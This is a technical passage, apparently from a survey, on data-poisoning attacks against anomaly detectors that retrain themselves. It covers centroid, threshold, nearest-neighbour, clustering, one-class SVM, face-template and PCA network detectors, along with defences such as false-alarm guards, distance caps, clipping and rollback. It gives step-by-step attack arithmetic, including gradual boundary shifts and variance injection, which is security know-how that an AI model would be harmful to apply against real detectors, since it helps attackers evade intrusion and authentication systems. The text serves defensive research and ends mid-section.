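When the attacker's share is 30%, each honest reading that drops out of the region moves the balance point far enough for the next one to drop out too. Eventually no honest readings remain in the region, and the attacker fully controls the training data.

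Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a false-alarm guard. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, the system treats this as evidence of an attack and restores a safe model. In Kloft and Laskov's preprint, it also switches off learning for a time. As long as the guard has not tripped, the detector accepts at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the honest points. Leaving out the rest can move the honest pull towards the target by at most α radii, because every honest point lies within one radius of the original centre. In the worst case the balance becomes

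$$\nu+\alpha(1-\nu) = (1-\nu)(1-\alpha)\,D,$$

and the ceiling is

$$E(D)\;\le\;\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)} .$$

For ν = 0.15 and α = 0.005, the ceiling is 0.15425/0.84575, or about 0.182, compared with 0.176 when the detector rejects nothing. A strict guard therefore preserves nearly all of the original guarantee. With α = 0.1, the ceiling rises to 0.307.

The published critical shares use the simpler formula without rejections. At α = 0.005, the share below which the bound guarantees safety on average falls from 15.2% to 14.8% for the WebDAV exploit, and from 5.5% to 5.0% for WebAdmin. (The journal article prints two conditions the wrong way round: the one under which an attack must fail, and the one under which the guard lets learning continue. The proofs and experiments use them as described here.)

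The proof also requires the honest data to be symmetric about the original centre along the attack direction, so that resetting the detector doesn't favour the attacker. Kloft and Laskov concede that this symmetry may not hold with some kernels.

A guard can limit displacement even when the attacker's share is large, because it trips once the region excludes too many honest points. But the attacker can reach many targets before that happens. In the sensor example, the detector accepts the target reading of 56 when its mean reaches 51, just before it starts to reject 46, so a guard that trips at the first rejected honest reading is too late. For a single measurement with a Gaussian distribution and a radius that initially excludes 0.1% of honest values, the region can move about 0.22 radii before it rejects 0.5% of them. All 20 web exploits needed a shift of less than 0.18 radii. Web requests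 are not a single Gaussian measurement, but the comparison suggests that the guard is mainly useful for keeping the share ceiling intact and can't replace that ceiling.

### Counting false alarms

To choose α, Kloft and Laskov ran poisoning attacks with different shares and measured the false-alarm rate on 500 held-out innocent requests. They recorded the highest rate over 10,000 arrivals and ten runs, and concluded that α = 0.005 would not disrupt normal operation. The measurement is coarse, since a rate of 0.005 on 500 requests falls between two and three false alarms.

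For real use, they suggest storing new training data until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate confidently, for example for 24 hours. On the Fraunhofer server, a day's traffic would produce about 15 false alarms at the initial rate of 0.001 and about 73 at the threshold, an easy difference to see. Waiting a day also averages out short bursts.

A live detector can count its alarms but can't identify the false ones. The experiment avoided this problem because every held-out request was benign. If the guard counts all alarms, an attacker can trip it with about 60 obviously malicious requests a day, far fewer than a poisoning attack needs. The system then keeps reverting to its old model and never adapts, which makes this an availability attack on the guard.

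An attacker can also dilute the measured false-alarm rate. Successful poisoning points raise no alarm, so if the system divides alarms by total traffic, an attacker who supplies 50% of the traffic makes the rate look half as high as it is. To avoid both problems, analysts have to check the alarms, or the operator needs a fresh supply of trusted reference data. The data must be recent because the guard has to measure how the detector treats current honest traffic.

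Legitimate drift in traffic also triggers the guard. Restoring the safe model is then the wrong response, because the older model fits the new traffic worse and produces more false alarms. The guard doesn't distinguish drift from an attack, so the operator needs another way to tell which has occurred.

### A cap on each step and a cap on total distance

An operator can avoid some of these assumptions by restricting the movement of the centre itself, most simply with a fixed limit on how far it can move per round. With a limit of 0.01 radii a day, a burst of malicious requests can do little damage overnight, and honest data can undo it later if the attacker doesn't return. But a persistent attacker needs only six days to reach the nearest of the 20 exploits, 18 days to reach the furthest and 100 days to move the region by a full radius.

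A step cap doesn't lower the share ceiling either. At the ceiling, the honest and malicious pulls already cancel, so the centre's expected change is zero. A lower learning rate also leaves the ceiling unchanged and only slows the attack, because it scales honest and malicious updates alike. Kloft and Laskov note that multiplying every update by a constant changes their bounds only by a constant factor. A step cap delays the attack, which is useful only if someone inspects the detector in the meantime.

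A cap on the total distance the centre can move is much stronger. The operator stores a centre $c^{*}$ computed from trusted data, and if retraining would move the current centre more than $Br$ from $c^{*}$, the system stops it at that distance. Any point more than $(1+B)r$ from $c^{*}$ then remains outside the region, since it is always more than $r$ from the current centre. This holds even if the attacker controls every new point and sends them all in one burst. It requires only a clean starting model and a fixed radius, and doesn't depend on false alarms.

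To stop all 20 exploits, $B$ would have to be below 0.058, and the detector could then follow honest drift by no more than 0.058 radii. If the drift went further, false alarms would increase until the operator checked new data and stored a new trusted centre. Renewing the centre often lets the detector adapt again, but the protection then depends on how well the operator checks the data. If the operator automatically moves $c^{*}$ to the current centre every week, the total cap becomes a step cap again.

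A softer rule pulls the centre back towards $c^{*}$ at every update. In machine learning this is a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages parameters from moving too far from a chosen value. If the pull is σ times the distance from $c^{*}$, with honest data averaging at $c^{*}$, the balance is

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu+\sigma}.$$

With σ = 1, an attacker who supplies 15% of the points can move the region by only 0.081 radii instead of 0.176, and even one who supplies every point can't move it by more than one radius. The drawback is that if the honest mean shifts permanently and nobody attacks, the centre moves only $1/(1+\sigma)$ of the way to the new mean, or half the distance at σ = 1.

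Recent work on certified learning uses a similar idea. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attacker who watches a model learn and chooses each malicious point accordingly. Their update for estimating a mean is the average-out rule with an optional noise term. They bound the attacker's long-run average gain as follows. Let θ be the current estimate, θ′ the next one, $z$ the injected point and ℓ the loss that the attacker wants to increase. For any function λ of the estimate, the average loss is at most

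$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big\{E[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

Over a long run, the changes in λ average out to zero, so only the loss remains. If λ is quadratic, finding a good bound is a tractable optimization problem.

The guarantee covers an adaptive attacker, but only one who chooses points from a fixed ball around the true mean. Kloft and Laskov's attacker can use a boundary that moves with the detector. With a fixed ball of radius $r$, the long-run mean lies at most $\nu r$ from the honest one, so a 50% share moves it by at most $0.5r$ instead of $r$, and full control moves it by at most $r$ instead of an unlimited amount. An operator could get this protection by using the current region to raise alarms and the original trusted region to select training data, but the detector could then learn nothing from honest data that had drifted outside the original region.

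Bose and colleagues tested their certificates for linear classifiers on image datasets, with 1 to 5% of the data malicious. None of the attacks they tried raised the loss above the certified bound. They did not test anomaly detectors. A bound on average loss is also weaker than what a detector needs, because an attacker may have to evade it only once.

### Clipping and noise

The caps above act on the whole detector, while clipping limits the influence of each training point. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which every point contributes a gradient, a vector that indicates how to change the parameters. The system shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length κ before averaging the gradients.

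*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses this limit to certify training. If an attacker replaces up to $k$ points in a batch of $b$, the worst case for each parameter comes from removing the $k$ smallest contributions and adding $k$ contributions of size κ. With clipping, every contribution lies between −κ and κ, so the average can change by at most $2\kappa k/b$. For ten malicious points in a batch of 1,000, this is 0.02κ. The certificate computes these bounds over a range of possible parameters because earlier malicious points may already have changed them. Each training step adds some uncertainty, so for a detector that retrains indefinitely, a bound on one step, like any step cap, does not limit the total change unless something also pulls the model back.

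Experiments with classifiers suggest that clipping can make a single targeted attack less likely to succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that a clipping length of 0.1 reduced the success rate of a one-shot attack from 46.58% to 9.33% for a simple classifier of shopping records. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 50% to 21%. These experiments did not test a detector that is retrained repeatedly, which would let an attacker add more points after each round.

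How much clipping helps a centroid detector depends on where the honest points lie. Attack points sit at the boundary, so clipping always weakens them. If honest points are much closer to the centre, clipping affects them less and the ceiling falls. For Gaussian honest data, a radius that excludes 0.1% of them and a 15% attacker, very strong clipping lowers the ceiling for a single measurement from 0.176 to about 0.07. With 250 independent measurements, honest points also lie near the boundary, and a rough calculation puts the ceiling at about 0.16. The web requests had about 250 important dimensions, so clipping might have helped very little there.

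Differentially private training combines clipping with random noise so that the trained model reveals little about any individual record. For a privacy parameter ε, changing one training point multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) applies this to anomaly detection, on the argument that a model that barely depends on any one point should also ignore a handful of outliers. It tests an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits with added outliers and also tries the method on Hadoop file system logs.

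The limit to a handful of points matters because the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ changed points. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one malicious point can raise the chance of a bad outcome by about 11%. The 88 requests that the hardest web exploit needed could raise it by a factor of more than 6,000, which makes the guarantee useless. A smaller $\varepsilon$ tightens the bound but generally requires more noise, and repeated training on the same stream weakens the guarantee further.

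Bose and colleagues also report that adding noise protected mean estimation in their 20-dimensional simulations, particularly when they adapted the shape of the noise to the data. This is puzzling because, in their update rule, zero-mean noise doesn't change the average displacement and adds scatter around it. Against the best possible attacker, that can't reduce the mean squared error they measured. Relying on added noise to protect a centroid detector would be unwise without an independent test.

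### Quotas for sources

Capping how much training data any one source may provide limits the attacker's share more directly. If each address can contribute at most 1% of the window, an attacker needs six addresses to reach the critical share for the WebAdmin exploit and 16 for WebDAV, however much traffic each address sends. The cap protects well where sources are authenticated, such as the sensors in a factory, and poorly where an attacker can easily get new addresses. It may also discard legitimate data from a proxy that many people share.

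No published work seems to have tested per-source quotas for self-filtered detectors. The nearest evidence comes from federated learning, where many clients train a shared model by sending in updates. *KeTS* (2025) compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. Defences that compared clients with one another became much less accurate as the number of attackers grew, because malicious updates distorted the comparison. *KeTS* quickly detected clients that began honestly and later turned malicious, because their new updates did not fit their history. A gradual attacker would be harder to catch this way, because each update can stay close to the one before.

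### Rollback

If prevention fails, an operator can return to an earlier version of the detector. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a procedure for neural networks that learn a series of tasks without keeping old examples. The system saves the network's weights before each task, trains, and examines how the weights changed. If the change looks poisoned, it restores the saved weights and skips the task. The threshold for this test comes from an initial task that the operator knows is clean.

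That suits an attack concentrated in one task, but a gradual attack may never produce a single change large enough to fail the test. If the attacker moves the region by 0.01 radii a day and the operator notices on day 20, going back one day removes only a twentieth of the displacement. The operator needs a copy from before the attack began but usually doesn't know when that was, so it makes sense to keep a long series of old versions and at least one trusted model that automatic retraining can't overwrite.

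The operator must restore the training data as well. If the attacker's points remain in the window, the next retraining will bring the displacement back. The same will happen if a neural detector has clean weights but a poisoned buffer of old examples.

If operators can roll back an update, they can be less strict about accepting it, which can matter a great deal when legitimate data change. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) examines rules for deciding when a retrained intrusion detector should replace the one in use. Where drift had already badly degraded the old detector, each additional layer of caution lost part of the improvement available from retraining, and one of the strictest rules lost almost all of it. The paper recommends a limited delay, enough data to test the new model and the ability to roll back, rather than more checks before an update. Its experiments assumed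 that no one had tampered with the training data, drift alarms or test data, so they measured the improvement lost through caution but not the protection it might give against an attacker.

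## How the region can grow or extend towards one point

The ceiling of ν/(1−ν) on the displacement applies to a ball of fixed radius, which can extend further in one direction only by covering less in the opposite direction. Many detectors also refit the radius, or the whole boundary, when they retrain. An attacker may then be able to enlarge the region, or extend it towards one target, without pushing any honest data outside it. The worked examples below illustrate this and are derived from the detectors' definitions.

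### Refitting the threshold

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly so that attackers could not poison it. If the radius is learned instead, how much an attacker can gain depends on the rule for refitting it.

If a detector has a fixed centre and resets its threshold in each round to the 99th percentile of the distances it has just accepted, an attacker can't raise the threshold, because none of those distances exceeds the current threshold. But the rule cuts off the most distant 1% of the honest data in the first round and 1% of what remains in each later round, so after 69 rounds it rejects half of the honest points that it used to accept.

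An operator who notices this will probably add a safety margin. Suppose the new threshold is 1.05 times the largest accepted distance. The attacker sends one point per round, exactly on the boundary, and after $t$ rounds

$$r_t = 1.05^{\,t}\, r_0 .$$

The radius doubles in 15 rounds. The most distant of the 20 web exploits lay 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so under this rule four requests in four rounds would be enough, compared with about 179 when the attacker has to drag the centre of a detector with a window of 1,000. Honest traffic doesn't slow the attack, because the largest value in a batch doesn't depend on how many smaller ones there are. No honest point leaves the region either, so a false-alarm guard isn't triggered. The attacker has to keep a recent point at the edge until the exploit goes through, because the threshold falls again once the attack points leave the training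 data.

Applying the margin to the 99th percentile is much safer, because the attacker must then supply more than 1% of the accepted points in every round. With less than that, the percentile falls among the honest points, and the threshold can't exceed 1.05 times a distance that honest data reach. On the Fraunhofer server, with 14,500 requests a day and daily retraining, the attacker would need about 147 requests a day instead of one.

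The detector must compute the percentile from accepted points only. If it includes the distances of rejected points, anyone who supplies more than 1% of the traffic can set the threshold as high as they like in a single round. A fixed maximum radius, computed from trusted reference data, limits the region's growth under any of these rules.

### Stepping stones

Some detectors have no single radius. Suppose that a detector accepts any point within $h$ of a stored point and stores every point it accepts. The target lies $10h$ from the nearest stored point. The attacker sends a point $h$ from that stored point on the straight line towards the target, then one at $2h$, and so on up to $9h$. The detector accepts each point because it is $h$ from the one before. The ninth is $h$ from the target, so the detector now accepts the target too.

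For a target at distance $d$ the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{h} \right\rceil - 1$$

points, where the brackets mean rounding up. There is no shorter route. Every accepted point lies within $h$ of a stored one, so by the triangle inequality it can be at most $h$ closer to the target than the closest point already stored.

Acceptance depends only on the nearest stored point, so legitimate data elsewhere, however plentiful, would not change the number of points the attacker needs. Adding points can only enlarge the detector's region, so false alarms on legitimate data don't rise. A sliding window helps little, since the attacker's latest point only has to stay in the window until the next one arrives. The retraining schedule matters more. The filter compares all the points in one batch with the same stored data, so the attacker can advance only one step per retraining. The attack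 therefore takes nine rounds, or nine days if the operator retrains daily.

The operator can force the attacker to inject more points by requiring $k$ stored points within $h$ instead of one. The first $k$ injected points can then come no closer to the target than $9h$, because all the honest points are at least $10h$ from it. The next $k$ can come no closer than $8h$, and so on. The detector accepts the target only when $k$ stored points lie within $h$ of it, so the attack takes at least $9k$ injected points. If $k$ honest points sit close together at the start of the line, the attacker can succeed with exactly $9k$ by sending $k$ copies at each step. That is 45 points with $k=5$ and 180 with $k=20$. The attack still takes only nine rounds, because all the copies for one step can arrive together.

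A larger $k$ also makes the detector reject honest behaviour that is normal but rare. Because copies count as neighbours, the requirement works better if the $k$ points must come from different sources.

If the detector instead sets the required number of points as a share of its window, the attacker needs more points when there is more honest data. At 1% of a window of 1,000, each step takes ten points and the whole attack takes 90. With a window of 100,000, the attack takes 9,000 points. A stricter rule accepts only points within $h$ of trusted reference data. A chain of points then can't extend the region beyond that distance, but the detector can't follow honest drift beyond it either.

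### Bridges between clusters

Clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups, have a similar weakness. Single-linkage clustering repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, so a few points in the gap between two groups can join them. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit the idea of bridging to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn, and turn it into an optimization problem. Their attacker knows the data and the algorithm, may add a limited number of points, and chooses them to maximise

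$$\left\lVert YY^{\top}-Y'Y'^{\top}\right\rVert_F ,$$

where $Y$ records which cluster each original point belonged to before the attack and $Y'$ records it afterwards. The entry of $YY^{\top}$ for a pair of points is 1 if they share a cluster and 0 otherwise, so the quantity grows with the number of pairs that the attack joins or splits. In tests on malware samples and handwritten digits, a fairly small percentage of added points did serious damage to the clustering.

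A follow-up, *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014), showed that an attacker can do this with working programs. The researchers attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. They added actions to malware samples while leaving the original malicious behaviour intact, and found that poisoned samples making up 3% of the data could completely subvert the clustering.

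Neither paper covers the attack that threatens a self-filtering detector. Their poisoning attacks are availability attacks, meant to disrupt the clustering as a whole. The 2013 paper also describes a targeted attack, obfuscation, in which the attacker disguises malicious samples so that they fall inside an existing cluster and tries to leave the other data grouped as before. This is closer to evasion. The algorithms in both papers clustered every point they received, whereas a self-filtering detector would reject points placed in the middle of a gap. An attacker who wants one target accepted needs only one bridge, but against such a detector would have to build it outwards from the edge, one step per round.

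DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that builds groups only around points with enough close neighbours, can also be poisoned. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) reports that Crussell and Kegelmeyer published an attack on it in 2015, together with a defence. The paper also lists an attack on complete-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their furthest members instead of their closest.

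### The outlier allowance

A one-class support vector machine has an outlier allowance η, the largest share of training points that may fall outside the region. This allowance determines how many copies of a target are enough to guarantee that it is accepted.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines*, give the standard form of the training problem. Each of the $n$ training points receives a weight $\alpha_i$, subject to

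$$0\le \alpha_i\le \frac{1}{\eta n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1 ,$$

and the boundary depends on the weighted sum of the points. (Their text calls the parameter a lower bound on the share of outliers, but these constraints make it an upper bound.) At the optimum, any point strictly outside the region has the maximum weight. If $k$ points are outside, their weights add up to $k/(\eta n)$. The total can't exceed 1, so $k$ can't exceed $\eta n$.

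Suppose more than $\eta n$ training points are identical. The machine gives them the same score, so either all of them are outside or none are. They can't all be outside, because their weights would then add up to more than 1. So none are outside, and the machine accepts that point as normal.

With η = 0.01 and a training set of 1,000, an attacker who can put 11 copies of the target into the set therefore gets it accepted after one round of training, no matter how far it lies from the honest data. If the points are similar but not identical, at least $k-\eta n$ of them end up inside. Fewer copies may also succeed, because η is only the maximum fraction of points the machine can leave out. With η = 0.1, the attacker needs 101 copies to guarantee success, but the machine then tends to leave out about 10% of the honest data as well. The same arithmetic applies to trimmed versions of these methods,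 which discard a set fraction of the training points.

The result also holds for a common kind of deep one-class detector, in which a neural network first maps each input to a new position. Training then minimises the squared radius of a ball plus a penalty of $1/(\eta n)$ for each unit by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. If $m$ points are outside the ball, increasing the squared radius by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the total penalty by $m/(\eta n)$ times as much, so a larger ball lowers the objective whenever $m$ exceeds $\eta n$. The network doesn't affect this argument, because it maps identical inputs to the same position.

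### What self-filtering changes

A self-filtering detector rejects copies of the target before they reach the training set, but the attacker can instead send copies of a point on the current boundary. If these copies make up more than a fraction η of the training set, the retrained detector must also accept them, but its region is not guaranteed to extend any further.

Support vector data description fits the smallest ball with the same kind of allowance, and self-filtering prevents that ball from growing. If every training point lies inside the current ball, keeping that ball incurs no penalty, so the refitted ball can't have a larger radius. It can still move, and a smaller ball in a new position may cover some space outside the old one. This can't happen in one dimension, because the fitted interval never extends beyond the smallest and largest training points.

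A safety margin removes this protection. With the same ten sensor readings from 46 to 54 and η = 0.05, the method fits the interval from 46 to 54, because it can't leave out any readings when there are fewer than 20. If the operator widens the fitted radius by 5%, the region runs from 45.8 to 54.2. The attacker sends 54.2, and the refitted region reaches 54.405. Each further reading at the new edge increases the distance from 46 to the upper edge by 2.5%. Nine readings in total bring the edge to 56.24, past the target of 56. The centroid detector accepted 56 after three readings, but by then it had begun to flag the honest reading of 46. Here the lower edge stays just below 46, so the attack causes no false alarms.

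With more data, the attacker has to add several points at every step to get a new position included in the refitted region. In a window of 1,000 points with an allowance of η = 0.05, 51 copies of a point at the edge guarantee that it is included. The allowance has roughly the same effect on a one-class detector as a percentile rule has on a threshold, because both make the attacker supply a share of the data instead of a single point.

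Deep one-class detectors that retrain their networks are harder to analyse. Retraining can change the network so that it maps the target into the refitted ball, even if the ball stays the same size. Limiting the radius or the movement of the centre therefore doesn't limit what the detector may come to accept.

### Experiments on poisoned one-class machines

The measured effects of poisoning on one-class machines are small, but the attacks were also weak. In *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019) trained machines on images of one kind, such as the handwritten digit 9, and used another kind, such as the digit 8, as anomalies. The attacker moved some of the anomalies between 40% and 70% of the way towards the centre of the normal data and added them to the training set, where they made up 5% of the points. The machines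 were trained in one batch, with no filter.

On three image datasets, poisoning lowered the F-score by at most 1% on distorted anomalies. The attack did not aim at a particular target point, and its points were spread out. The 5% share of attack points may also have been too small. In another test, on a simulated radio network, η was 0.13, so the machine could have left out every attack point using less than half of its allowance. Ozbek and colleagues also measured small losses for a one-class support vector machine on water-treatment data, using attack readings that had not been optimised.

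Weerasinghe and colleagues propose a defence that draws many random projections of the data into fewer dimensions and keeps the one in which the training data form the most compact cloud relative to their distance from the origin. The defence reduced the rate of missed anomalies by 7.25% on street-number images, 9.75% on photographs and 24.87% on handwritten digits. Since poisoning had done so little harm, most of this improvement probably comes from the projected detector spotting distorted anomalies better, whether or not anyone had poisoned its training data. When there was no attack, a plain centroid detector missed fewer anomalies than the defended detector on two of the three datasets.

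The theorem that accompanies the defence gives no protection. It states that the weight vector $w$ of a machine trained on clean projected data and the weight vector $w'$ of one trained on poisoned data satisfy

$$\lVert w\rVert \le \lVert w'\rVert + \tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{r},$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions after projection. But each weight vector is a weighted average of vectors whose $r$ entries all lie between −1 and 1, so its length is at most $\sqrt{r}$. The inequality therefore holds whatever the attacker does.

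### Poisoning a face template

Face recognition is a more realistic test of gradual poisoning because some systems update themselves from samples they have accepted. A phone stores a set of measurements of its owner's face, called a template, and compares each new face with it. To adapt to ageing, beards and changes in lighting, the phone may add accepted samples to the template without the owner's approval. An attacker can exploit this to make the phone accept a second face as well as the owner's.

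In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) design such an attack for someone who can stand in front of the camera but can't tamper with the phone. The attacker has one photograph of the victim but doesn't know the stored template or the exact boundary. The target point is the attacker's own undisguised face. A neural network turns each face into a vector of features, and the attacker uses this network to compute patterns for the frames of coloured glasses. The first pair shifts the attacker's features close enough to the victim's for the system to accept them. Each accepted sample then moves the region closer to the attacker's face, so later pairs disguise less.

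Rejected attempts are risky for the attacker because a phone may demand a PIN after several failures. The attacker therefore practises on other people's faces to estimate how strong a disguise must be before the system accepts it. With only ten practice pairs, attempts that used this estimate produced an accepted sample 79 to 83% of the time.

The experiments used 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, three face-recognition networks and ten enrolled images per victim. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The following success rates include failed attempts in the count and give the range over the three networks, with old and new samples weighted equally:

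| How the system judges a face | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the template's centre | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance from the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The nearest-sample system is the stepping-stone detector with $k=1$, and it was by far the easiest to poison. This may be because one well-placed sample can connect two unrelated faces. One of the networks, ResNet-50, produced vectors of length one, and the system accepted a face within 0.876 of a stored sample. If two unrelated faces give vectors at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, but a point midway between them on the sphere is 0.77 from each, which is within the acceptance distance.

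Giving recent samples more weight made the centroid system much easier to poison. This raised the attack's success rates after three injections from 9–20% to 55–86%.

Victims would have noticed little, because the rate at which the system rejected them barely changed. A false-alarm guard would therefore help little, and Lovisotto and colleagues add that a phone usually has no spare set of the owner's images for measuring false alarms. They contrast this small change in rejections with an earlier attack on a system that held only five images and discarded old ones. That system rejected its owner more than 40% of the time after five injections and more than 90% after ten.

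These success rates assume that the attacker knows the network. When the attacker computed the glasses on a different network, 5 to 30% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts, even though the attacker could practise against the real system. Most of the others failed because the glasses never produced a sample that the system accepted. The experiments also favoured the attacker because the researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, instead of having someone print and wear them, and because the victim contributed no new samples during the attack. Honest samples would have slowed the attack on the centroid system but not on the nearest-sample system.

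Lovisotto and colleagues' defence checks the direction of each update. For every new sample $x_i$, they compute the vector between it and the template's centre, and the cosine of the angle between consecutive vectors. Poisoning samples all lie in roughly the attacker's direction, so their cosines are high, while the owner's samples scatter more. If two consecutive samples are too well aligned, the system removes them from the template.

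They compared poisoning sequences with more than 1.1 million legitimate updates. When the detector was set to miss poisoning pairs and flag legitimate ones at the same rate, that rate was 5.4 to 7.9%, depending on the network. The detector caught over 99% of attacks on the centroid system at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's photographs, but it also wrongly flagged up to about one legitimate update in 13. For owners who put on glasses or sunglasses, the error rate rose to between 11.3 and 14.6%, because glasses also shift the features in a consistent direction.

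The detector needs two samples to compare, which is too late for many attacks on a nearest-sample system, where one injection often succeeds. Lovisotto and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. If the owner unlocks the phone between two injections, the attacker's samples are no longer consecutive, so the detector never makes the comparison that would expose them.

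## Principal-component detectors: injected variance and a robust replacement

A principal-component detector accepts as normal a region that, unlike a ball, extends without limit along the directions of greatest variance. Once an attacker has poisoned the training data to rotate this region towards the target, a later attack can therefore evade detection almost regardless of its size. A group at Berkeley and Intel that included Nelson demonstrated this on a detector for backbone networks, then built a more robust version.

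### From link counts to a residual

A backbone network carries traffic between a few cities. Each pair of entry and exit points defines a flow, which may cross several links. Operators routinely count the traffic on every link, but measuring every flow separately takes substantial resources. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot set out to find surges in single flows from the link counts alone.

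Let $f$ list the traffic in each flow during one time interval. The routing matrix $R$ has a 1 wherever a flow passes over a link and a 0 elsewhere, so the link counts are

$$y = Rf .$$

A week of ten-minute counts on a network with 49 links gives a table with 1,008 rows and 49 columns. The detector subtracts each column's mean and finds the direction along which the rows vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In the two networks Lakhina and colleagues studied, three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variance, and the strongest followed the daily rhythm that the links share.

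The procedure for choosing how many directions count as normal checked them in order until it reached one along which some measurement was more than three standard deviations from the mean. It assigned that direction and all later ones to the residual. This left four normal directions every time.

With those four directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, the part of a new measurement that the normal subspace does not explain is

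$$\tilde y = (I-PP^{\top})(y-\bar y),$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean. The detector raises an alarm if $\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold $Q$. Lakhina and colleagues took $Q$ from an existing formula, the Q-statistic, which uses the variances along the residual directions to estimate the value that normal traffic exceeds with a chosen probability β. The formula assumes Gaussian data.

The method worked well on clean traffic. In one week of data from Sprint's European network, it found all nine large surges and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene, a network that linked American universities, it found five of six large surges and raised ten false alarms in 1,002 normal intervals.

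A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with traffic. If the flood adds δ units to flow $q$, it adds $\delta R_q$ to the link counts, where $R_q$ is that flow's column of the routing matrix. Lakhina and colleagues give a condition that guarantees detection:

$$\delta > \frac{2\sqrt{Q}}{\lVert (I-PP^{\top})R_q\rVert} .$$

The denominator, which Nelson calls the residual rate, is the length that each unit of extra traffic in a flow adds to the residual. It falls to zero if the flow lines up exactly with the normal subspace. Lakhina and colleagues had already noticed that the subspace aligns more closely with the flows that have the largest variance, which makes surges of a given size harder to detect in those flows. An attacker can therefore make surges in any flow harder to detect by adding variance to that flow.

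### Turning the subspace

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose normal traffic varies independently along two axes, with variance 4 on the first and 1 on the second. A detector that keeps one component keeps the first axis, so the residual is the second coordinate. If the traffic is Gaussian and the threshold is set to flag 0.1% of it, the detector flags anything more than 3.29 from zero on the second axis. A flood that moves the traffic to 10 on that axis sets off an alarm.

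Now replace one training point in ten with points at +6 and −6 on the second axis, in equal numbers. The variance there becomes

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 36 = 4.5 ,$$

while the variance on the first axis falls to $0.9\times 4 = 3.6$. The second axis is now the first component. The flood at 10 lies exactly along it and has a residual of zero, and so would a flood at 1,000. The residual is now the first coordinate, and a threshold refitted to its variance lies at about 6.2. Honest traffic exceeds that about 0.2% of the time, so the operator would see hardly any more false alarms than before.

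Self-filtered retraining would reject those points, because 6 is well outside the original threshold of 3.29. The attacker can get there in steps. Suppose that the operator trains afresh each round on the newest accepted data, that the attacker supplies a tenth of them, and that the threshold follows the residual variance:

| Round | Attack points | Variance on second axis | Variance on first axis |
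|---|---|---|---|
| clean | none | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | ±3.29 | 1.98 | 3.60 |
| 2 | ±4.63 | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| 3 | ±5.74 | 4.20 | 3.60 |

The attacker's points in each round inflate the residual variance, which raises the threshold and lets the next round's points lie further out. After the third round, the first principal component switches to the second axis. In this example, the attacker has to supply about 7% of the points for this to happen. With a smaller share, the variance on the second axis levels off before it exceeds the variance on the first. The minimum share depends on how far apart the two variances were at the start, and would have been very small if they had been nearly equal.

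The attacker can do better by injecting traffic in amounts that rise and fall with the existing traffic. Suppose the attacker injects a variance of 1 on the second axis. If the injected amounts are independent of the existing traffic, the total variance on that axis is 2, which is less than the 4 on the first axis, so the first component doesn't move. If the injected amount is instead half the first coordinate at each moment, the injected variance is still 1, but the two axes are now correlated and the first component turns by about 32 degrees.

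### Three attackers with different knowledge

On a real network, the attacker can't place data points freely. Nelson assumes an attacker who controls computers or a router at one entry point and can add traffic, which he calls chaff, along the flow they plan to attack later. This attacker can't delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the link counts. Nelson compares three such attackers.

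The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random in each interval whether to add a fixed amount.

The locally informed attacker sees the current traffic $x_s(t)$ on the entry link and adds

$$\big(\max\{0,\;x_s(t)-m\}\big)^{\theta},$$

where $m$ is typically the mean traffic and θ controls the strength of the attack. This attacker sends nothing when the link is quiet and most when it is busiest, so the chaff reinforces the daily rhythm that dominates the normal subspace.

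The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could have this knowledge in practice, but the case indicates how far variance injection can go. The exact optimisation problem is too hard to solve, so Nelson simplifies it to choosing the chaff $A$, within a fixed total, that maximises $\lVert (X+A)R_q\rVert$, where $X$ is the centred table of link counts. The solution puts all the chaff on the links of the target flow, rather than on a very large flow that shares links with it, so an attacker who controls only the target flow's entry point can already put chaff in the right place. The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally in all the normal directions, which Nelson concedes is untrue of real networks.

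### Poisoning a week of Abilene traffic

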